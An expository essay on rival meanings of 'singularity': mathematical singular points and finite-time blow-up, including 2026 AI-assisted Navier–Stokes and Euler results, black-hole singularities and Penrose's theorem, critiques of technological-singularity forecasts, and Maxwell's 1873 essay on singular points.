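# Rival notions of the singularity: what the word means in mathematics, physics and forecasting, and whether there is more than one

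## What a singularity is in mathematics

In mathematics, where the word "singularity" is oldest, it means a point at which a function or an equation is undefined, becomes infinite or stops being well behaved in some other way. Physicists use the word for a breakdown of spacetime, such as the one general relativity predicts inside a black hole. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", conditions in which an influence too small to notice determines which of several very different outcomes occurs. Since the middle of the twentieth century, writers on technology have also used "the singularity" for a coming upheaval in human affairs, but they disagree about whether it would be growth that becomes infinite by a fixed date, a runaway increase in machine intelligence or a limit to prediction.

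These claims are separate. Machines could design better machines in a runaway sequence without any quantity becoming infinite, and the future could become impossible to foresee for reasons unrelated to growth. Speaking of "the singularity" also assumes that there is one such event and that it happens to everybody at once. The mathematics gives no support for this assumption, since a function can have any number of singularities, each usually at a particular place.

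The term came into mathematics through geometry. Eighteenth-century writers on algebraic curves called a point singular if the curve was exceptional there, such as by crossing itself or coming to a sharp cusp, as the curve y² = x³ does at the origin. Nineteenth-century analysts applied the word to functions, and in 1876 Karl Weierstrass distinguished points where a function goes to infinity from those where it behaves much more erratically, which he called essential.

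### Kinds of singular point

The standard example is 1/x, which behaves normally everywhere except at x = 0, where it has no value because division by zero is undefined. As x approaches 0 from above, 1/x grows without bound, reaching 1,000 at x = 0.001 and a million at x = 0.000001. As x approaches 0 from below, it takes equally large negative values. The graph has a vertical asymptote at x = 0, a line that the curve approaches but never reaches.

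A singularity need not involve infinity, however. The function sin(1/x) stays between −1 and 1, but it oscillates ever faster as x approaches 0. It goes through about 14 full waves between x = 0.1 and x = 0.01, and about 143 between 0.01 and 0.001. Because it has no limit at 0, it cannot be made continuous there by assigning it a value.

The absolute value |x|, which is x with any minus sign dropped, is a still milder case. It has a value everywhere and no gaps, but its graph has a corner at 0. The slope is −1 to the left and +1 to the right, and the corner has no slope. Mathematicians differ on whether to count this as a singularity of the function or only of its slope. Either way, one has to say which quantity is singular, which matters for the fluid equations below.

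Some singular points are only gaps in a formula. MathWorld's example is z²/z, which gives 0/0 at z = 0 but equals z everywhere else. Defining the function to be 0 at z = 0 fills the gap, so the singularity is called "removable". It comes from how we write the function, much as the jump in longitude at the North Pole comes from how we write positions.

The last kind belongs to complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. These numbers have the form a + bi, where i² = −1, and fill a plane, so one can approach a point from any direction, not just from left or right. Functions with a complex derivative are far more constrained than functions on a line. If such a function stays bounded near an isolated gap, the gap is removable, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Removable singular point* sets out. The function therefore cannot oscillate near the gap and stay bounded, as sin(1/x)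 does on the real line. The complex function sin(1/z) stays between −1 and 1 along the real line, but it grows without bound along the imaginary axis as z approaches 0, and its size is already above 11,000 at a distance of 0.1 from the origin.

An isolated singular point that is not removable is either a pole or an essential singularity. At a pole, such as that of 1/z at 0, the size of the function goes to infinity from every direction. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point* defines an essential singularity as one where the function has no limit, finite or infinite. The lecture notes *Contour integration* use e^(1/z) as their example. As z approaches 0 from the right along the real line, the function grows without bound, reaching about 22,000 at z = 0.1. From the left it shrinks toward 0, and is about 0.00005 at z = −0.1. Along the imaginary axis its size stays at exactly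 1 while its value circles the origin faster and faster. A series expansion around the singular point also distinguishes the two types. The series for e^(1/z), which begins 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³), has infinitely many negative powers of z, while the series at a pole has only finitely many negative powers.

Émile Picard proved around 1880 that in any disc around an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z) the exception is 0. The function equals 5, for example, at z = 1/(1.609 + 2πik), where 1.609 is the natural logarithm of 5 and k is any whole number. As k grows, these points approach the singularity at z = 0, and the same method works for any target value other than 0. So even if we know that z is very close to the singularity, we know almost nothing about the function's value. Near a pole,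 by contrast, the function's absolute value grows without bound as z approaches the pole.

### How an infinity can come from ordinary starting values

In all these examples, the singularity is visible in the formula. But a differential equation, which is a rule for how fast a quantity changes, can produce a singularity even when the rule is smooth and the starting value is ordinary.

The first example is dx/dt = x, starting from x = 1 at time t = 0. The quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size. The solution, x = e^t, is exponential growth, which means growth at a constant percentage rate. At t = 1, x is only about 2.718, and it stays finite at every later time.

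If the rule is instead dx/dt = x², dividing both sides by x² gives (1/x²) dx/dt = 1. The left-hand side is the rate of change of −1/x, so −1/x = t + C for some constant C. Since x = 1 at t = 0, C is −1, and rearranging gives x = 1/(1 − t). At t = 1 the denominator is zero and x is infinite.

| Time t | x if dx/dt = x | x if dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.649 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.460 | 10 |
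| 0.99 | 2.691 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.716 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.718 | infinite |

The second column of values shows hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with size, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at a fixed date. An infinity reached in this way is a finite-time singularity. The formula 1/(1 − t) gives negative values after t = 1, but these have no connection with the process that started from a value of 1, so the solution describes that process only up to the singularity.

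The two equations differ in how long each doubling takes. Under dx/dt = x, every doubling takes the same 0.693 units of time, so infinitely many doublings take forever. Under dx/dt = x², the step from 1 to 2 takes half a unit, the step from 2 to 4 takes a quarter, and the next takes an eighth, so infinitely many doublings take one unit in total.

The same thing happens with a population whose growth rate doubles each time the population does. Suppose it grows continuously at 2% a year until it has doubled, then at 4% until it has doubled again, then at 8%. The first doubling takes 34.7 years, the second 17.3 and the third 8.7, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 69 years. Most of the growth comes absurdly late. A population that started at one million would stand at about a billion with 25 days to go, and at about a trillion with 35 minutes to go. (If the rate rose smoothly with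 the population, and not in jumps at each doubling, the infinity would arrive sooner, after 50 years.)

A quantity can grow at an ever-rising percentage rate without reaching a singularity. If dx/dt = f(x) with f positive, the time x takes to go from a starting value to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) over that range, and there is a finite-time singularity exactly when this integral is finite. Starting from x = 1, the integral is 1 for f(x) = x² and 10 for f(x) = x^1.1, so even a power slightly above 1 produces a singularity. For f(x) = x ln x, starting from x = e (about 2.718), the percentage rate also rises without limit, but the integral is infinite. The solution, e raised to the power e^t, passes 500 million by t = 3. This is super-exponential growth, since it eventually outpaces every exponential, but x stays finite at every t.

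The steps must also be able to shorten without limit. Suppose a population breeds only once a year, and each year adds the square of its present size. Starting from 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, but it is still finite in every year. Whether a real process can reach a singularity therefore depends partly on whether it has a shortest possible step.

One quantity can become infinite without anything dramatic happening to the others. If an idealised ball's first hop takes one second and each later hop lasts half as long as the one before, the ball completes infinitely many hops within two seconds. The frequency of its bounces is infinite at that moment, but physically the ball comes to rest.

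### None, one or infinitely many

Functions differ widely in how many singularities they have. The function x² has none on the number line, 1/x has one, and the tangent function has infinitely many, one at every odd multiple of π/2. Infinitely many singularities can also accumulate around a single point. The function 1/sin(1/z), another of MathWorld's examples, has a pole at 1/(πn) for every non-zero whole number n, so any disc around 0 contains infinitely many poles, and 0 is itself a singularity. The series z + z² + z⁴ + z⁸ + … converges inside the circle of radius 1, and the function it defines there has a singularity at every point of the circle.

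One can speak of "the" singularity of a differential equation only after fixing a starting value, because whether and when the solution becomes infinite depends on that value. Under dx/dt = x², a quantity that starts at 2 when t = 0 becomes infinite at t = 0.5, and one that starts at 0.01 becomes infinite at t = 100. A quantity that starts at zero or below never becomes infinite.

A singularity in one part of a system may or may not spread to the other parts, depending on how they are coupled. If x starts from 1 and y from 0.5, and each independently follows the squared rule, x becomes infinite at t = 1, when y has only reached 1. y does not become infinite until t = 2. If y instead starts from 1 and grows at the rate x·y, it becomes infinite at the same moment as x. If it starts from 1 but grows only at the rate √x, it reaches just 3 at t = 1, although its speed at that instant is infinite.

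### Blow-up in the equations of fluid flow

Fluids are a much harder case of the same problem, and 2026 was the year in which mathematicians and AI systems settled its main questions. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid treated as a continuous substance:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, keeps the fluid incompressible. The term (u·∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, and is quadratic in the velocity, like the x² above. Viscosity counteracts this term by smoothing out differences in velocity. Without viscosity, the equations are Leonhard Euler's. Jean Leray showed in 1934 that the Navier–Stokes equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but he left open whether a flow that starts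 smooth must stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

A flow that starts smooth need not stay smooth, even with no outside force. Tao (2026) recorded the two latest proofs on 20 November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved finite-time blow-up for the unforced Euler equations in three dimensions, and Alpöge and Buckmaster did so for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations. Both teams relied heavily on AI, and both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster numerically built an approximate flow that is discretely self-similar, meaning the same pattern recurs at ever smaller scales and ever shorter intervals. They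 then used rigorous perturbation theory to convert the approximation into an exact solution.

The run of results had begun in September with flows driven by an outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blow-up under a smooth force for the Euler equations and two simpler models. The underlying strategy is due to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Tao (2026) outlined it in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. It starts with a gentle flow and adds a fine-grained correction, chosen to sharpen the flow a good deal while needing very little extra force to sustain it. This step is repeated on finer and finer scales, and in the limit the flow blows up while the total force stays smooth.

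On 8 September OpenAI published the corresponding result for Navier–Stokes, which a group of about 10,000 AI agents had found. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves it for every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region, and at t = 1 its speed becomes infinite while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. This settled the Millennium problem, because the official statement allows a smooth outside force.

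The flow is a shrinking vortex. Fluid spirals in towards an axis, speeds up, and escapes along the axis in both directions. If τ is the time remaining, the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks very slightly more slowly, and its top speeds grow very slightly faster than 1/τ^(1/2). With a hundredth of the time left, the core is a tenth as wide and the fluid in it moves a little over ten times as fast. The volume of the core falls faster than the square of the speed rises, so the energy in the core goes to zero. The hard part of the proof is keeping the force smooth. Acceleration, pressure and the other terms each become infinite, so the construction adds trains of small pulses around the core to make the infinities cancel.

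This singularity occurs at a single point, the origin, where the speed diverges at t = 1. At every other point, the velocity, the pressure and all their derivatives approach finite limits, and outside a bounded region the fluid never moves. Because of this singularity, no smooth solution with the same force and bounded energy exists for all time. Only solutions in Leray's generalised sense continue past t = 1.

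Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argued that OpenAI's computer-checked Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof in ordinary mathematical language. This objection bears more on the singularity's location than on its existence, because the location depends on the written construction, while the Lean proof establishes the blow-up independently.

Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg had already made the same point about location more generally in 1982. They proved that the singular points of a broad class of generalised Navier–Stokes solutions form a set too small, in space and time together, to fill even a short piece of a curve. Their theorem allows isolated singular points but rules out a whole line of fluid breaking down at once. Tao does not say where the November singularities occur, but this bound applies to a finite-energy Navier–Stokes blow-up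 at any location.

That bound depends on viscosity, which the Euler equations leave out, so less is known about their singularities. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, also from September, proves that blow-up can occur, again without an outside force. At each stage of the construction, the existing flow amplifies a small ripple until the ripple is strong enough to amplify a finer one. The velocity gradient, which measures how sharply the fluid's speed and direction change from place to place, becomes infinite, but the speed itself need not. The construction makes these gradients grow at the origin, but the theorem establishes only that the steepest gradient anywhere in the fluid becomes infinite, not that the flow stays smooth away from the origin. Earlier researchers had obtained Euler blow-up from rougher starting flows, one smooth except at a point and another smooth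 except on a circle, so mathematicians have had to consider shapes other than a point.

None of these theorems shows that blow-up is typical. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) summarised the September result as showing that the equations "can sometimes" blow up. They do not always do so, since a fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest for ever. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) treats the singularity as a point where the equations fail as a model of the fluid, beyond which one would have to track the particles individually.

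## Singularities in physics and what they say about a theory

When a model of a fluid breaks down, physicists can say where and when, because space and time exist independently of the fluid. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has no such background. Its equations describe the geometry of spacetime itself, and there is no location without a well-behaved geometry. Some physicists and philosophers therefore prefer to speak of "singular spacetimes" rather than of singularities as things in a place, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains. Physicists also needed more than forty years to work out which of the theory's infinities were features of spacetime and which came from their choice of coordinates.

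### The two infinities in Schwarzschild's solution

Within weeks of the publication of Einstein's equations in November 1915, the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild had solved them exactly for the space around a single point of mass. The solution is a metric, a formula that converts differences in coordinates into the times and distances that clocks and rulers measure. In its textbook form, with the speed of light set to 1 and sideways motion left out, it reads:

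ds² = (1 − r_s/r) dt² − dr²/(1 − r_s/r)

Here t is the time on a distant clock, and r is defined so that a sphere around the mass has area 4πr². The Schwarzschild radius r_s is proportional to the mass and is about 3 km for the Sun and 9 mm for the Earth. In ordinary bodies it lies deep inside, where the formula does not apply because it describes only empty space. If a body shrinks inside its own Schwarzschild radius, the formula has two infinities. At r = 0, the term r_s/r is infinite. At r = r_s, the expression in brackets is zero, so the second term, which is divided by that expression, is infinite.

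Schwarzschild's own version of the solution had only one singularity. In *On the Gravitational Field of a Mass Point according to Einstein's Theory* (1916), he chose his constants so that the discontinuity fell at the origin of his coordinates, where he had put the mass. That origin corresponds to r = r_s in the textbook form. The mathematician David Hilbert, who used the textbook form, counted both r = 0 and r = r_s as singular, and this became the standard view.

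The infinity at r = r_s disappears if one replaces t with a different time coordinate. Penrose, in *Gravitational Collapse*, gives the usual choice, which in the present notation is v = t + r + r_s log(r − r_s). A small change in v is then dv = dt + dr/(1 − r_s/r). Solving for dt and substituting it into the metric produces a term dr²/(1 − r_s/r), which exactly cancels the troublesome one. What remains is:

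ds² = (1 − r_s/r) dv² − 2 dv dr

This formula is finite at r = r_s. The infinity at r = 0 remains, and no choice of coordinates removes it, because the curvature of spacetime also diverges there. One standard measure of curvature, 12r_s²/r⁶, has the same value in all coordinates, and it is finite at the Schwarzschild radius and infinite at r = 0. The infinity at r_s is therefore a coordinate singularity, which means it comes from the choice of coordinates.

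Physicists took decades to settle this point, although the algebra takes only a few lines. Arthur Eddington found suitable coordinates in 1924, and in 1933 Georges Lemaître, the Belgian priest and cosmologist, stated outright that the singularity at r_s was "fictitious". The physicists David Finkelstein, George Szekeres and Martin Kruskal made this the accepted view only between 1958 and 1960.

Einstein never adopted it. When the mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked him in Paris in 1922 what would happen if a mass shrank inside its Schwarzschild radius, Einstein jokingly called the problem the "Hadamard catastrophe". Two days later he argued that the pressure at the centre would become infinite first, so no such body could exist. In 1935 he and Nathan Rosen wrote that a singularity brings so much arbitrariness into a theory that it "actually nullifies its laws".

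Later historians found Einstein's position baffling, but Norton (2024), in *Einstein Against Singularities*, argues that it was consistent. Einstein and Rosen took empty, flat spacetime, rewrote it in the coordinates of a uniformly accelerating observer, and declared a singularity where the new formula degenerated. Physicists today would judge the formula by the geometry and find fault only with the coordinates, which give infinitely many labels to one event, as longitude does at the North Pole. Einstein knew how his coordinates mapped onto the flat spacetime. On Norton's reading, he still considered a fault in the formula a fault in the physics, because he treated the formula as basic and the geometry as only an aid to finding it.

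### What Penrose proved

The infinity at r = 0 was harder to dismiss, though many tried. In 1939 J. Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated the collapse of a perfectly spherical ball of pressureless dust and found that it shrinks to zero size in a finite time, as measured by a clock falling with the dust. Sceptics could attribute this result to the perfect symmetry, which makes every grain fall toward the same point. Real stars are lumpy and rotate, and Kurt Gödel had found a rotating model universe with no singularity.

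Penrose's *Gravitational collapse and space-time singularities* (1965) removed the need for symmetry. He took up the question because astronomers had just discovered quasars, whose enormous energy output suggested that very large masses might be collapsing. His theorem has three assumptions. There must be an "instant of time", infinite in extent, whose conditions determine everything earlier and later. Gravity must never push light rays apart, which holds in Einstein's theory if energy is nowhere negative. And there must be a closed trapped surface at some moment.

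When a sphere gives off a flash of light, the light going inwards normally forms a shrinking sphere and the light going outwards a growing one. If gravity is strong enough, both shrink, and the original sphere is called a trapped surface. Every sphere inside the Schwarzschild radius has this property. Senovilla and Garfinkle (2014) stress in *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* that the definition uses only inequalities, so a small dent or bulge in the collapsing star does not remove the trapped surface.

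The proof works by contradiction. Suppose every light ray could be followed forever. Rays leaving the trapped surface are already converging, and gravity makes them converge faster. If c is the rate at which a bundle of rays converges and λ measures progress along it, then dc/dλ is at least c²/2. This is the squared growth rule that gives x = 1/(1 − t), so c becomes infinite within a finite stretch. That infinity is only a focus, where rays cross as they do behind a lens, and it occurs in flat spacetime too. But the region that the surface can influence is bounded by these rays, and each leaves the boundary after a finite stretch, so the boundary is closed and finite. Penrose's first assumption requires this boundary to fit, without overlapping itself, into an infinite space of the same dimension. It cannot, just as a whole circle cannot be laid along a straight line without doubling back.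 So at least one light ray must end before it reaches its focus.

A spacetime is geodesically incomplete if it contains a geodesic, the path of a light ray or a freely falling body, that stops after a finite stretch and cannot be continued. An observer falling along such a path would experience only a finite amount of time before it ended. To exclude trivial cases, such as a spacetime with a piece cut out, physicists normally require that the spacetime cannot be extended into a larger one.

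Saying that a path ends is different from saying that density becomes infinite. Penrose's theorem does not establish where or why the path ends, or that density or curvature diverges there. Amal Kumar Raychaudhuri's less general theorem of 1955 does yield infinite density, but only for matter without rotation or pressure. A path can also end without infinite density. Schwarzschild's solution contains no matter, yet the curvature grows without limit as a traveller falls towards r = 0. At the tip of a cone-shaped spacetime, paths end even though the curvature around the tip is zero.

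Even incompleteness does not fully define a singularity. The physicist Robert Geroch constructed a spacetime in which every freely falling observer can go on forever, but the path of an astronaut in a rocket with limited fuel ends after a finite time. Most physicists would want to call this spacetime singular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no fully satisfactory definition exists.

### The horizon, the singularity and the failure of the theory

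Popular accounts of black holes tend to treat the event horizon, the singularity and the failure of our theory as one thing. An observer who stays outside would experience each differently from one who falls in.

The event horizon is the boundary from behind which no signal reaches an outside observer. In a black hole that does not rotate, it lies at the Schwarzschild radius, r = r_s. If an astronaut falls in while sending a flash every second by her own watch, a distant colleague receives the flashes at ever longer intervals, ever redder and fainter, and never receives one that she sent after crossing. To him she seems to slow down and fade just outside the horizon. A clock held still 1% above the Schwarzschild radius runs at about a tenth of the rate of a distant one. The astronaut crosses in a finite time by her watch and notices nothing special. Light from outside still reaches her, and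 if the black hole is large, the difference in gravity between her head and her feet is slight. Some horizons exist only for particular observers, such as accelerating ones, but everyone who stays far from a black hole agrees on where its horizon is.

The outside observer never sees the singularity, because no light from inside the horizon can reach him. The astronaut can't see it in advance either. Inside the horizon of a non-rotating black hole, r behaves like a time, so r = 0 is a moment in her future, and no light from it can reach her beforehand. In the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has about four million times the mass of the Sun, the fall from horizon to singularity would take less than half a minute by her watch. The growing difference in gravity across her body would kill her before she reached the singularity.

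The theory's failure is a fact about physicists' knowledge and need not coincide with either. General relativity works well outside the horizon, so the distant observer sees no sign of failure. The astronaut would leave the theory's range shortly before r = 0, once quantum effects on gravity became large, which is roughly estimated to happen at about 10⁻²² metres for a black hole of ten solar masses. Physicists don't know what she would meet there, because the prediction that her path ends comes from a theory that no longer applies. Failure may also begin elsewhere. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, and Engelhardt and Nagar (2026) note in *A Quantum Singularity Theorem for the Evaporating Black Hole* that in this process the usual approximate theory goes wrong even where curvature is low.

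The horizon and the singularity can exist separately. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder writes, "A black hole with the singularity removed is still a black hole" (Hossenfelder (2014), in *What is a singularity?*). A singularity without a horizon would be "naked", or visible from outside. Penrose's theorem does not rule out naked singularities, but he later conjectured that they do not occur in nature. *A Quantum Weak Cosmic Censorship and Its Proof* (2026) presents an argument for a version of this conjecture that allows for quantum effects.

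Each black hole has its own singularity, formed at its own time, and anyone who stays outside all the horizons never meets one. There is only one Big Bang singularity, and it is in everybody's past. In the expanding models that Alexander Friedmann found in 1922, all distances shrink to zero at a finite time in the past, which he called the "creation time". This did not happen at some point in space that one could have watched from a distance. The theorems differ in the same way. Penrose's theorem guarantees only that some path ends, whereas Stephen Hawking showed that if all of space is expanding at no less than some minimum rate, every freely falling path traced backwards ends within a finite time. Hawking (1966) took such results to suggest that Einstein's theory "probably breaks down in very strong fields", and did not conclude that time must have begun at the singularity.

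### Whether the singularities will survive

Most physicists share Hawking's caution about the Big Bang, but they are divided about black holes. Chen, Halper and Afshordi questioned 85 participants at a 2024 conference on black holes for *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025). For *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), Afshordi, Halper and colleagues put similar questions to 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society.

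| View | Copenhagen conference | *Physics Magazine* |
|---|---|---|
| Matter falling into a black hole is crushed into a singularity | 29% | 40.5% |
| It becomes part of a "fuzzball", a quantum object without a horizon | 16% | 14.3% |
| It bounces out into our universe or another | 22% | 11.3% |
| The Big Bang was a beginning of time with a singularity | 11% | 19.5% |
| The Big Bang means only that the universe evolved from a hot, dense state | 68% | 68.4% |

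Neither sample was random, and some respondents may have reported what general relativity predicts rather than what they expect to be true. Still, the conference respondents, who included specialists in the subject, were less willing to accept the singularity.

Penrose's original assumptions fail for an evaporating black hole, because evaporation needs negative energy and, once the hole has gone, there may be no single instant whose state determines what happens at all other times. Engelhardt and Nagar proved that some light rays still end under weaker assumptions. The main physical one is that the area of a horizon, suitably scaled, plus the entropy of everything outside it never decreases. Their proof is semiclassical, meaning that it treats matter as quantum but spacetime as smooth. It therefore shows that quantum matter alone does not remove the singularity, but leaves open what happens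 when spacetime itself follows quantum rules. *Constraints on the resolution of spacetime singularities* (2025) starts from the common belief that Einstein's theory is only the first part of a fuller one, and uses a similar entropy principle to limit how the fuller theory could avoid singularities.

Other researchers have changed the law of gravity. *Regular black holes from Oppenheimer-Snyder collapse* (2025) repeats the 1939 calculation with extra terms that matter only where curvature is high. With infinitely many such terms, the dust collapses without becoming singular, but a finite number is not enough. In *Regular black hole formation in four-dimensional non-polynomial gravities* (2025), Bueno, Cano and colleagues built theories with three dimensions of space and one of time in which collapsing stars and shells also form black holes without singularities. These theories show that a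 consistent alternative is possible, but they are not evidence that gravity works this way, because physicists designed them to avoid singularities and tested them on perfectly spherical collapses. *How to find regular black-hole islands in the swamp* (2026) proposes a way to narrow down the candidate theories. It assumes that if real black holes have no singularity, each successive correction to Einstein's theory should weaken the singularity a little, and it discards theories whose corrections do not.

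### Hut's argument about technological forecasts

The astrophysicist Piet Hut argues in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017) that a predicted singularity has always meant that a model had reached its limit and that new laws remained to be found. His main example is the atom. In the first model, electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. But according to the physics of the time, a circling electron would radiate away its energy and, in far less than a second, spiral into the nucleus, where the attraction becomes infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the following decades they built quantum theory. Hut holds that the singularity in a black hole is likewise shorthand for an unknown core that a better theory will describe, and that one should read forecasts of a technological singularity in the same way.

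The rule that an infinity marks where a theory breaks down has a good record. The Navier–Stokes blow-up fits it, but for black holes it is still a prediction. Hut writes that physicists "know" the word "singularity" is only shorthand, which is a stronger claim than the surveys support.

Hut's two examples also differ in how much of the prediction was wrong. Electrons in an atom never spiral in, so that model fails from the start. Stars do collapse, since astronomers observe black holes, and a theory that removed the singularity would still include the horizon and almost all of the collapse. An infinity at the end of a calculation therefore shows that the model fails somewhere, but not how early. If a technology that follows x = 1/(1 − t) leaves the curve at x = 2, it does so at t = 0.5, having only doubled. If it leaves at x = 1,000, it never reaches the predicted infinity, but it has still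 grown a thousandfold, as forecast.

Forecasters who use such curves mostly accept this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He suggests reading the date of the infinity much as Hut does, as a time before which something missing from the model must take over. He thinks a model can still succeed if it fits a long stretch of growth better than equally simple rivals and explains why growth is so fast. Hut's argument therefore refutes the infinity but not the forecast of very fast growth. However, the date at which a curve becomes infinite is not by itself evidence that anything will happen then, so forecasters need separate evidence about where the curve stops fitting.

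The argument also applies to fewer cases than Hut suggests. His example of technological growth is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he describes as exponential and already levelling off. A rule about division by zero does not apply to exponential growth, which always stays finite. The case against extending such a trend rests on evidence that it is slowing. The rule is also irrelevant to people who use "singularity" to mean runaway machine intelligence or a limit to prediction, unless they also claim that some quantity becomes infinite.

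### Hossenfelder's complaint about borrowed physics

Hossenfelder objects to the vocabulary. She quotes one writer who says the word comes from physics and means the unknowable centre of a black hole, and she answers that it comes from mathematics. Another writes that we cannot see past the technological singularity, just as we cannot see past an event horizon. She replies that there is no singularity at the horizon, that predictability does not fail there, and that anyone who jumps in will see what is inside. Taken literally, the horizon comparison would suggest that people living through the change would notice nothing special as it began. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the comparison with black holes, likened the future to the centre, not the horizon.

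Hossenfelder is right about the physics, but she goes too far when she adds that there are about 17 definitions of the technological singularity and that none has anything to do with a real singularity. A growth model whose solution becomes infinite at a fixed date has a singularity in the ordinary mathematical sense, whether or not the world follows the model. A reader made this point in the comments, describing machines that improve their successors ever faster until the time between generations falls to zero. Hossenfelder replied that a theory of progress that diverges has left the range in which it applies, and that she objected to the word, not the idea.

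## Maxwell's singular points and small causes with large effects

Maxwell applied the word "singularity" to human affairs some eighty years before anyone used it for a technological upheaval, and his sense of the word doesn't require anything to become infinite. He set out the idea in *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, a talk he gave to a small Cambridge club on 11 February 1873. The members were older men who had belonged to the Apostles, a student discussion society, in the 1850s. Lewis Campbell and William Garnett name the theologians Lightfoot, Hort and Westcott among them in their 1882 biography of Maxwell, which prints the talk in the chapter *Last Essays at Cambridge*. Maxwell asked whether the progress of physics favoured determinism, the view that earlier conditions fix every event, over free will.

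Determinists had found a new argument in the conservation of energy. Hermann von Helmholtz had compared the body to a steam engine, and in 1872 the physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond argued that a mind could not move matter without disturbing the total amount of energy. Maxwell, an evangelical Christian, accepted the physics but also believed that people choose between right and wrong. *The Pointsman* (Stanley 2008) traces his answer to a letter of 1862, which compares the soul to a railway pointsman, who decides which track a train takes while the rails bear the thrust. Maxwell still needed to explain how such a slight act could steer a body. The physicist Balfour Stewart supplied the missing idea by dividing mechanical systems into stable and unstable ones, with a balanced egg as an example of the unstable kind.

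### Same causes and like causes

Maxwell granted that the same causes always have the same effects, but objected that this rule is of little use because exactly the same conditions never recur. In practice people rely on a different rule, that "from like antecedents follow like consequents". It holds only where a small error in the data leads to a small error in the result, as in his example of the larger motions of the solar system.

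Maxwell's first example of the rule failing comes from optics. A ray of light bends when it enters a crystal, and a slight change in the ray's direction normally changes the bend only slightly. But some crystals have two special directions, called ray-axes. If a ray travels almost along one of them, a small change in its direction makes it leave the crystal in a very different direction. Maxwell attributed this to "a singularity in the properties of the ray-axis", and he expected more complicated phenomena to have far more singularities.

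He then listed a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight, a word that starts a war, a scruple that stops a man from doing what he wants, and a spore that blights the potatoes. In such cases, he wrote, the system has stored energy that it can release only when it reaches a certain configuration, and the work needed to reach it bears no definite proportion to the energy released. The crystal does not fit this description because it only redirects the light, so a small cause can act either by releasing stored energy or by redirecting something.

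The small cause may also matter less than it seems to. If a forest is so dry that any spark will set it alight, a particular spark may determine only when the fire starts, because another would have come along. Likewise, if two countries are already on the verge of war, the word that sets them fighting may determine only when the war begins. Maxwell does not distinguish these cases from those in which the fire or the war would otherwise never have happened, and historians often cannot tell which kind they are dealing with.

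People can also deal with an unstable system without predicting what it will do. Chemists in Maxwell's time did not know exactly what made gun-cotton, an explosive, go off by itself. Maxwell observed that they were less interested in predicting when it would explode than in finding a kind that never had under given conditions, even with slight irregularities in manufacture and storage.

Maxwell's broadest claim is that "Every existence above a certain rank has its singular points", and that the higher the rank, the more it has. He does not define rank, but his reason is that cases of instability multiply very rapidly as the number of variables increases. A simple calculation supports him. A resting state is stable only if the system returns to it after a small disturbance in any direction. If each independent direction were as likely to be unstable as stable, a one-variable system would be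 stable half the time, and a ten-variable system only one time in 1,024.

Living things do not come together at random, however, and many of their mechanisms, such as those that keep body temperature steady, damp small disturbances. The motions of many separate parts can also average out. Nobody can follow the individual molecules in a gas, but its pressure is steady. Maxwell similarly held that singular points are isolated and take up no appreciable part of a person's life, so one can often predict what crowds will do, and what individuals will do in matters where their character is settled.

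### A ball near a watershed

Maxwell wrote that people "more or less frequently" find themselves on a physical or moral watershed, where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys they go down. For example, let x be a ball's distance from a ridge, positive to the right and negative to the left, and suppose the ball moves away at a speed equal to that distance, so dx/dt = x. A ball that starts at x₀ is at x₀e^t after time t. A ball that starts at +0.000001 reaches +1 after about 13.8 time units, because e^13.8 is roughly a million, and one that starts at −0.000001 reaches −1 in the same time.

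An observer whose instruments cannot detect a difference of 0.000002 cannot tell the two starting positions apart, so she cannot predict which valley the ball will reach. Halfway through the time it takes to descend, the ball is still a thousandth of a unit from the ridge. Instruments a thousand times finer could distinguish these two positions, but not positions a thousand times closer to the ridge, and a ball starting that close would take only 6.9 time units longer to come down.

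Nothing becomes infinite here, because the ball's distance from the ridge grows only exponentially, and a real ball soon reaches the bottom of a valley. The rule dx/dt = x − x³ includes the valley floors, at x = +1 and x = −1. Near the ridge it is almost the same as the earlier rule, but the ball slows as it nears either floor and never goes past it. At the singular point, x = 0, the speed is zero, so a ball placed exactly there would stay for ever.

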